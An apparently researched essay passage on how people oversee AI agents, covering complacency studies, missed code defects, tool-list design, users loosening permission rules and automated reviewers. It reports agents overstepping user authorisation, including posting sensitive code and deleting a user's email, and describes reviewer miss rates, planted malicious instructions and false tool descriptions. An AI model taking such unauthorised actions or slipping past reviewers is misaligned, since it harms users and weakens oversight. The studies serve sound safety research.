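The opposite prediction is that a limited agent will do its few jobs so consistently that people stop checking it. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiments on this kind of complacency in 1993. In a simulated cockpit, people who were not pilots steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, and participants were supposed to notice and step in.

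The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. When reliability was constant, people caught about a third of the faults the system missed, compared with about four fifths when it varied. In another experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, the problem of overlooking these faults largely disappeared.

These results suggest that standardisation could make people less attentive, since an action that always works the same way gives them little reason to look at it closely. They also suggest that studies in which people only review requests will make oversight look easier than it is. But the experiments varied the reliability of one automatic function, not the number of functions, so applying the results to a short list of actions is an inference.

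A trusting attitude doesn't necessarily make people careless. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured people's complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high for complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say this needs more research.

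### Confidence in faulty work

*Looks Fine to Me* is a more recent study, of 36 people using coding agents. All of them could program at least a little in Python, so the study included no non-experts. Each participant completed six tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed in two, and visibly failed the checks in the other two, where a comment pointed out the problem. Participants were warned in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

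Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they fixed the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In the first round of tasks, they were almost as confident when they had missed the silent defect (an average of 4.12 out of 5) as when they had fixed it (4.30). In 79% of the misses, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5. The paper doesn't report comparable confidence ratings for correct code or visible failures, or how often people "fixed" code that was already right, so readers can't use it to calculate d′, a measure of how well people distinguish faulty code from correct code.

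Participants did some checking beyond what the study required in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, but in 23 of those the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing the code with a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero and wasn't. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

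A weaker check also lowers the threshold. If the traveller's check catches only 39% of mistakes, it saves her about 12 minutes per mistake instead of 30, and the threshold falls from 94% to 86%. She would be right to check less often, although the assistant would also be less useful to her.

People may relax quickly once they see an agent do a task correctly. In the study, when a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. This evidence is weak, because only six people were in the second group and the defects varied greatly in difficulty. But one regular AI user described a similar tendency to the researchers in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

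Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Non-experts would presumably do even worse with code, though they may do better with hotel bookings, because anyone can recognise a wrong date if they look at it.

### Everyday errands with a short list of actions

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, studied people much more like the trip assistant's users. They analysed results from 248 online workers not selected for technical skill, though most had some experience with language models. An agent carried out six simulated errands using a prepared list of actions. It first wrote a plan, then turned each main step into a single action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest left everything to the agent.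 All participants said whether they trusted the plan and, later, the result.

This is how it went for the people who left everything to the agent:

| Errand | Quality of the plan | People who trusted the plan | Results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
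| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

In the study by He and colleagues, participants trusted an average of 87% of the good plans and 86% of the flawed ones. Trust counted as calibrated when a participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one, and the average score was 50% or 51% in all four groups. Someone who trusted all six plans without reading them would also have scored about 50%.

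That scoring is somewhat harsh, because the flawed credit card plan usually worked. The good Japan plan nearly always failed, because the agent then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. But people's trust didn't follow the results either. More people trusted the currency plan, which never worked, than the credit card plan. After the agent finished the Japan task, roughly 60% of the people who had left it to the agent trusted the wrong itinerary.

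Taking part in the work had mixed effects on the results and didn't reliably improve calibration. When people could approve or correct each action but not edit the plan, correct results for the Japan trip rose from 6% to 23%. When they could edit the plan but not the actions, correct results for the alarms fell from 95% to 75%, because some people spoiled a good plan. People who took part also found the work more demanding and felt less confident. Their lower confidence might have been useful if they had felt it about the flawed plans.

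He and colleagues didn't vary the length of the list of actions, but they did analyse why the agent failed. It produced a wrong result in 235 of 717 runs that had a good plan. It chose the wrong action in only 2.6% of these failures. In 48.9% it chose the right actions but filled in a wrong value, and in 48.5% it failed to produce a valid action. So someone who checked only the names of the actions would have missed nearly half of the failures, and removing unneeded actions from the list would have prevented very few. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model that makes far more mistakes than current ones, so the proportions may be different with newer models.

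People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging the results (a correlation of −0.20), and so were people more inclined to trust machines (−0.17). Singh and colleagues' experiment found the opposite of the second result. Both correlations are weak, but they give no reason to expect people to learn the right level of trust just by using assistants more.

### Where people look while an agent works

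Someone who watches an agent closely can still miss what it overlooks. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. They recruited 22 adults through social media and word of mouth. They didn't screen for technical skill, but nearly all the participants had degrees. Each person completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching a recording, which they could pause or stop.

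Supervision helped people avoid the manipulation in 10 of the 16 tasks, made no difference in the 4 where everyone avoided it anyway, and hurt in 2. With the ticked box, for example, the share of people who avoided it rose from 33% to 80%. At most about a dozen people did each task in each condition, and stopping the recording counted as avoiding the manipulation. Participants lost nothing by stopping, so they may have stopped more readily than someone who needs a hotel that night.

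Supervisors were more likely to avoid manipulation than when they worked alone, but slightly less likely to notice it. They reported seeing none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues found that supervisors' attention narrowed to the path the agent chose. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. A display that lists "search, select, book" would probably have the same effect, because it shows the hotel the agent chose but not the ones it rejected.

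Confirmation requests may be another weakness, because an agent that asks about a doubtful step still depends on the user knowing why it is doubtful. When Operator had earlier run the 16 tasks on its own, it stopped in five of them to ask the user for confirmation. Supervisors did worst on those same five tasks. For example, only 25% of supervisors avoided creating an unnecessary account, compared with 40% of people working alone. Some participants considered compulsory registration normal.

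People often don't watch the agent while it works. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 employees of a large technology company as they used real agents for open-ended tasks, such as prototyping a web tool or making short videos. Several worked in design or product management, but all of them used agents regularly, so they were not typical non-experts. The typical wait was a little over a minute. Participants switched away from the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time elsewhere.

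Those figures are for tasks on the agent's ordinary screen. Each participant also did a task, either before or after the ordinary one, with a side panel where they could ask about the work in progress. The panel also listed decisions the agent had made without instructions, such as the formula for how many dishes a party needs. With the panel, participants left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of the time elsewhere. Some noticed things they had forgotten to specify. Participants also found the work more demanding, and their time on the tab included time chatting with the panel. The published comparison covers attention and involvement, so it doesn't establish that people caught more mistakes.

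Leaving the agent to work alone may be sensible for someone who can't follow what it is doing. An interviewee without a technical background told Pu and colleagues, "I basically trust it." Such a person might be able to follow a short list of plainly named actions, but none of these studies tested that.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests detecting fading attention by checking whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much. The coding study offers some support, since participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of the extra time went on the repair itself. With a standard set of actions, faster reviews could also mean that the traveller has learned where to find the price and the date. An occasional test with a known mistake would help to distinguish this from fading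 attention.

### Telling people what an agent can't do

If people knew an agent's limits, they might adjust their trust without learning from mistakes. In the closest experiment, *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied how many functions people saw. They analysed responses from 270 adult Reddit users in the United States, whom they had not selected for technical skill. Participants read a discussion about vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. For some, the assistant offered only a summary, and for others it also labelled the topic and checked facts. A heading stated how many functions it had. Half of each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

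People who saw three functions rated the assistant as more versatile. But neither the number of functions nor the explanation reliably affected how able, honest or well-meaning people thought it was. About 17% of the people who saw a single function said afterwards that the assistant had performed more than one, even though the limit was clearly labelled.

This result counts a little against both predictions, since people didn't trust the more limited assistant noticeably more or less. But the test was weak. Participants saw only one page, the researchers had checked the assistant's output for accuracy, and none of its functions could spend money or delete anything. The experiment measured how much people trusted the assistant, not whether they accepted good work and rejected bad work. The difference between one function and three is also small compared with the difference between six actions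 and open access to a computer.

To use the threshold, the traveller needs to know where the agent goes wrong, which is different from knowing what it can't do. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) examines whether telling lay users about an AI system's limitations helps them judge how far to trust it, and describes the work as an initial step. In the coding study, after the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since every participant got the feedback.

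*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether users perceive an agent's reliability accurately. It recommends testing whether people judge agents better from measured success rates than from the agent's own statements of confidence, which can mislead them. A small standard set of actions would make such rates easier to collect, because a company could count how often "book" gave the right result across thousands of customers. To make the rates useful to the traveller, though, the company would have to report hotel and ferry bookings separately.

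## What does a smaller set of actions cost, and do the limits last?

A published success rate for "book" doesn't much help the traveller if her assistant can no longer finish planning the trip. If an agent with fewer actions does its job much worse than one with many, people will switch to the other agent or loosen the limits themselves.

Some researchers report that agents do better when they write their own code, and others that they do better with a few well-chosen tools. Most of the experiments changed how an agent calls its tools or how many it is shown at once, but left it able to do the same things, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

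### Writing code or calling tools one at a time

Suppose the trip assistant has to compare 30 hotels. It can request and read the prices one at a time, or it can write a short program that looks them all up and returns the three cheapest rooms. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) introduced CodeAct, an agent framework that uses the second method, and reported success rates up to 20 percentage points higher with up to 30% fewer actions.

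*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. Three agents attempted the same 119 tasks with 42 simulated tools for work such as billing, calendars and customer support. In one of four versions, the agent saw every tool and called them one at a time. In another, a small model first picked out the tools that looked relevant. In the other two, the agent wrote programs that called the tools, either with or without notes on the format of each tool's results.

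| Tasks completed | All tools, one call at a time | Chosen tools, one call at a time | Code, with notes | Code, without notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 82.4% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 56.3% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Code clearly helped Qwen and Nemotron, but Gemma's small gain could be due to chance. Code also cut the amount of text that all three agents processed by 70% to 90%. Without the notes, Gemma and Nemotron did far worse with code than with ordinary calls, probably because a program has to handle results that the agent hasn't seen yet.

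Whether code helps also depends on the model. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models call the same functions through code and through ordinary calls. Eleven did at least as well with code, but three older ones scored 20 to 27 points lower because they wrote line breaks in a form the computer couldn't run. Those three brought the average for code down to 77.0%, slightly below the 78.6% for ordinary calls.

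In both of these experiments, the programs called the same functions that the agent could have called one by one, so letting an agent write code need not give it more power. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a version in which the program pauses at each tool call until the application supplies the result, which gives the application a chance to refuse. The trip assistant could therefore write programs that use only its six actions, as long as the computer running them has no other access to her files or the internet. Oversight would still get harder in one respect, because a single approval request might cover 30 lookups and a message, all written in code that most travellers can't read.

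A short list of tools doesn't necessarily limit what an agent can do. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, replaced the usual tools of two coding agents with a single tool that runs code, which left almost no limit on what the agents could do. On 93 computing tasks and 100 repairs to existing software, the share of tasks solved changed by less than three percentage points.

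Better models seem to have made purpose-built tools less important, at least for writing software. Yang and colleagues write that SWE-agent, an early coding agent, scored 10.7 points higher with commands designed for it than with a plain command line. A later agent with only a command line solved over 74% of the problems on a related benchmark.

### Choosing from too many tools

A long list of tools can make an agent perform worse as well as confuse its user. When *MCP-Universe* (2025) connected agents to 94 tools, many of them irrelevant to the task, Claude 4.0 Sonnet's success rate on navigation tasks fell from 22% to 11%. According to Anthropic's *tool search* documentation, agents choose tools less accurately once they have more than 30 to 50 loaded.

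Companies have responded by showing agents fewer tools at a time. GitHub cut the built-in tools its Copilot agent starts with from about 40 to 13, and success on coding benchmarks rose by 2 to 5 points. Anthropic let its models search for tools as needed, which raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. In Rai's experiment, preselecting tools clearly helped only Nemotron, the weakest of the three agents.

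These agents kept all their abilities. GitHub put the other tools into four groups that Copilot can open, and Anthropic's models can still search the whole library. Anyone overseeing them therefore has as many possible actions to think about as before.

Designers can also divide the same abilities into more or fewer tools. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) did this for nine areas, including smart homes and healthcare, and tested nine small models that run on local computers. The agents completed 42% of tasks with eight to ten narrow tools, 49% with four, 42% with two and 36% with one. With a single tool, the agent has to specify each action entirely through the values it fills in, and in 28% of those runs it never called the tool.

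Choosing the right tools may also matter less than finding the right information. In *EarthVerse*, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave hints to an agent investigating natural hazards. Hints about which tools were useful raised its score by 2.2 points, an uncertain gain, while hints about which files were relevant raised it by 14.7 points.

Some evidence suggests that standard tools would help agents too. Willison discusses a report that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes add made-up fields when they call the editing tool in Pi, a rival coding product, so Pi rejects the call. Older Claude models did not do this. The suggested cause is that Anthropic trained the newer models on the editing tools in its own product. If so, training on one product's tools can cause errors with another's, much as a person who learned how "delete" works in one mail service can make mistakes after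 moving to another.

### What removing actions costs

When a company removes actions, the main drawback is that its agent can no longer finish some errands. If a short list of actions covers a share q of the steps people need, and the gaps fall at random, it covers every step of an n-step errand with probability qⁿ. A list that covers 95% of steps would fully cover 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of ten-step errands. In practice, the gaps cluster in certain kinds of errands, so an assistant for hotel bookings might do well on nearly every hotel errand and fail on every other kind.

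The few available measurements suggest that limits block much less legitimate work when they fit the task closely. In Yan's simulated day, choosing "never" for every category would have blocked more than half of the required actions. Hossain and colleagues used software to check each action against the user's specific request, and this prevented their agent from completing only a few legitimate tasks. But someone had to work out what each request allowed, and a traveller won't do that for every errand.

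### How users loosen limits

A user whose assistant stops one step short of finishing has an obvious reason to allow that step permanently. Anthropic published figures from June 2026 on how users of Claude Code do this:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and this share was growing by about 5 points every five weeks.
- 5% had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had one that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.
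- 62% of users had at some point switched off the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about a quarter of all active users wrote one that permissive.

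A rule that looks narrow, such as "allow Python", can let an agent do nearly everything that a limit had blocked. Some of these users may have had good reasons for loosening the rules, such as running the agent on a computer with nothing valuable on it. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making its automated reviewer the default. The figures don't show how often a loosened rule led to harm.

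Which rules apply also depends on the mode. When the automated reviewer is on, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to let any code run. These rules stay in the settings file and take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who wrote such a rule months earlier could easily forget about it.

These users are mostly developers, and no company appears to have published similar figures for people who use agents for everyday errands. The closest evidence is from Yan's participants, who set only 10 of their 140 rules to "do it automatically". But they supervised an agent for only one simulated day, so they had little time to get tired of its questions. Non-experts might loosen fewer limits than developers because they don't know how, or more because they don't see the risk.

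Designers could make permissions expire. If the traveller lets the assistant message anyone while she sorts out a missed connection, that permission could end with the trip, as she would probably expect. Anthropic's figures don't show whether people would accept this or be irritated by having to grant the same permission again.

### When a limit exists only in words

A user can also leave all of an agent's actions available and tell it what not to do. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon tested how well agents respect such limits. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the request, what counts as finishing it, and one or more actions that the user has not authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent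 to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

The researchers deliberately left the unauthorised actions available, and every task had a permitted way to finish. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and program to 26.6% for the worst.

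Across the 24 combinations, the share of tasks that agents finished had no correlation with the share in which they overstepped their limits. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to overstepping overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Agents overstepped more under ordinary pressures in the task (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). They overstepped less in runs where they consulted the user before finishing (14.0%, compared with 21.6%), but agents that ask may be more careful in other ways, so this doesn't prove that asking helped.

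The tasks came from cases in which agents had already gone wrong, so agents probably overstep less often on ordinary errands. But the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. Explicit instructions can work well. Yang and colleagues could not switch off one of Codex's editing tools, so they told it not to use the tool. In the runs they checked, the restricted versions used it 4 and 7 times, compared with 344 times for the unrestricted version. That instruction named a single tool, whereas users often leave the limits of a request unstated and assume the agent will infer them.

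A limit given in words can fail because the model has to interpret it, weigh it against the rest of its input and still have it available many steps later. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the researcher whose agent deleted her email had told it to wait for her approval, and this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction appears to have been lost when the agent condensed the mail to fit its working memory.

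An enforced limit is applied after the model decides what to do, so it doesn't depend on the model remembering or understanding it. If p is the chance that an agent attempts a forbidden action and m is the chance that the enforcing software misses it, the action goes ahead with probability p × m. If agents attempted forbidden actions in 19.2% of runs and the software missed 14% of them (as Yan's automatic sorting of tools did), a forbidden action would go ahead in about 2.7% of runs. This assumes that a blocked agent doesn't reach the same result with a different tool.

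### Who vouches for a tool's label

The reliability of an enforced rule about deleting depends on how accurately the tools are labelled. Under the Model Context Protocol, developers label their own tools with hints such as "read-only" and "destructive", and no central authority checks these labels.

A developer who mislabels a destructive tool as read-only could cause the user to lose files, whereas mislabelling a harmless tool as destructive only causes an unnecessary prompt. It is therefore reasonable for an application to ask for the user's approval because of an unverified label, but not to skip asking because of one.

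Agents, like people, read tool descriptions, and they rely on them to pick a tool and use it correctly. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) found that better descriptions cut the loss in performance by about 29% as researchers added up to 150 tools. This reliance also makes false descriptions dangerous. In a security test by Rai, one false description controlled which tools a general-purpose language model selected for an agent.

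Someone other than a tool's developer can enforce its label. If the traveller's mail provider gives the assistant a login that can only read messages, the mail tool can't delete any, whatever its developer wrote. She then has to trust her mail provider, whose business already depends on looking after her mail, rather than the tool's unknown developer.

Separating tools that read from tools that change things would also make the difference easier to check. Paschalides and colleagues tested this split with a two-tool design. Agents completed as many tasks with it as with eight to ten narrow tools, but fewer than with four. The protocol lets each developer decide whether to separate tools this way, so users can't count on it.

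### Narrow limits, an automated reviewer, or both

Enforcing narrow limits provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. An assistant with no way to pay can't overpay, even if the model makes mistakes and the user is too tired to notice. But the user has to handle any steps the assistant isn't allowed to take, and she still has to check the details of the actions it is allowed to take, such as the date on a booking. She also has to resist loosening the limits, which is difficult when they often get in her way.

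The alternative is to leave the agent with broad powers and have a second AI model review each action, as in Claude Code's auto mode. The second model can take context into account, so it can allow the $35 ride to the airport and block the lounge pass, which a single rule for all spending can't do. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

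The reviewer's weakness is that nobody can predict exactly what it will stop. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial with paid testers. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with artificial test cases, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic had improved it. In another commissioned test, none of 720 attempts to plant malicious instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models with the reviewer on. But without the reviewer, only 0.09% succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models. That rate implies an average of less than one success in 720 attempts, so the test provides very little evidence of what the reviewer added.

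An automated reviewer leaves the user with fewer decisions, but some of them are harder. She has to describe the task clearly, because the reviewer compares each action with what she asked for. She also has to check the results, since she no longer sees the steps. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. She then has to start judging actions herself just after the agent has repeatedly proposed ones the reviewer blocked, and she may be badly out of practice.

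Developers can block a few actions completely and let the reviewer judge the rest. Anthropic does some of this by designing the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords to outsiders, but this works only if the reviewer recognises those actions. The companies that Vorwerck interviewed go further. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous deletion commands in their settings. Gusto, a software company, limits what agents' tools can do before the reviewer sees a request.

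If fixed limits made half of all dangerous actions impossible and the reviewer caught 89% of the rest, 5.5% would get through, compared with 11% for the reviewer alone. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the actions that are easy to block with a fixed limit tend to be obvious, and a reviewer would usually catch them anyway. Fixed limits are most valuable when something has fooled the reviewer, since they don't depend on its judgement.

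People at these companies still keep some decisions for themselves. One engineer at Gusto checks every action by hand when he works on systems that customers depend on. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. At Garner Health, a manager configured the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their experience may be better than average. Their exceptions are still informative because they come from people who otherwise like the reviewer.

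They are also experts who know which commands to forbid. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, including many outside engineering, but its engineers built the controls and standard procedures around it. The traveller has no engineers to do this for her, so the company that makes the assistant would have to choose the fixed limits. She would then approve messages to other people and check the bookings before she pays.
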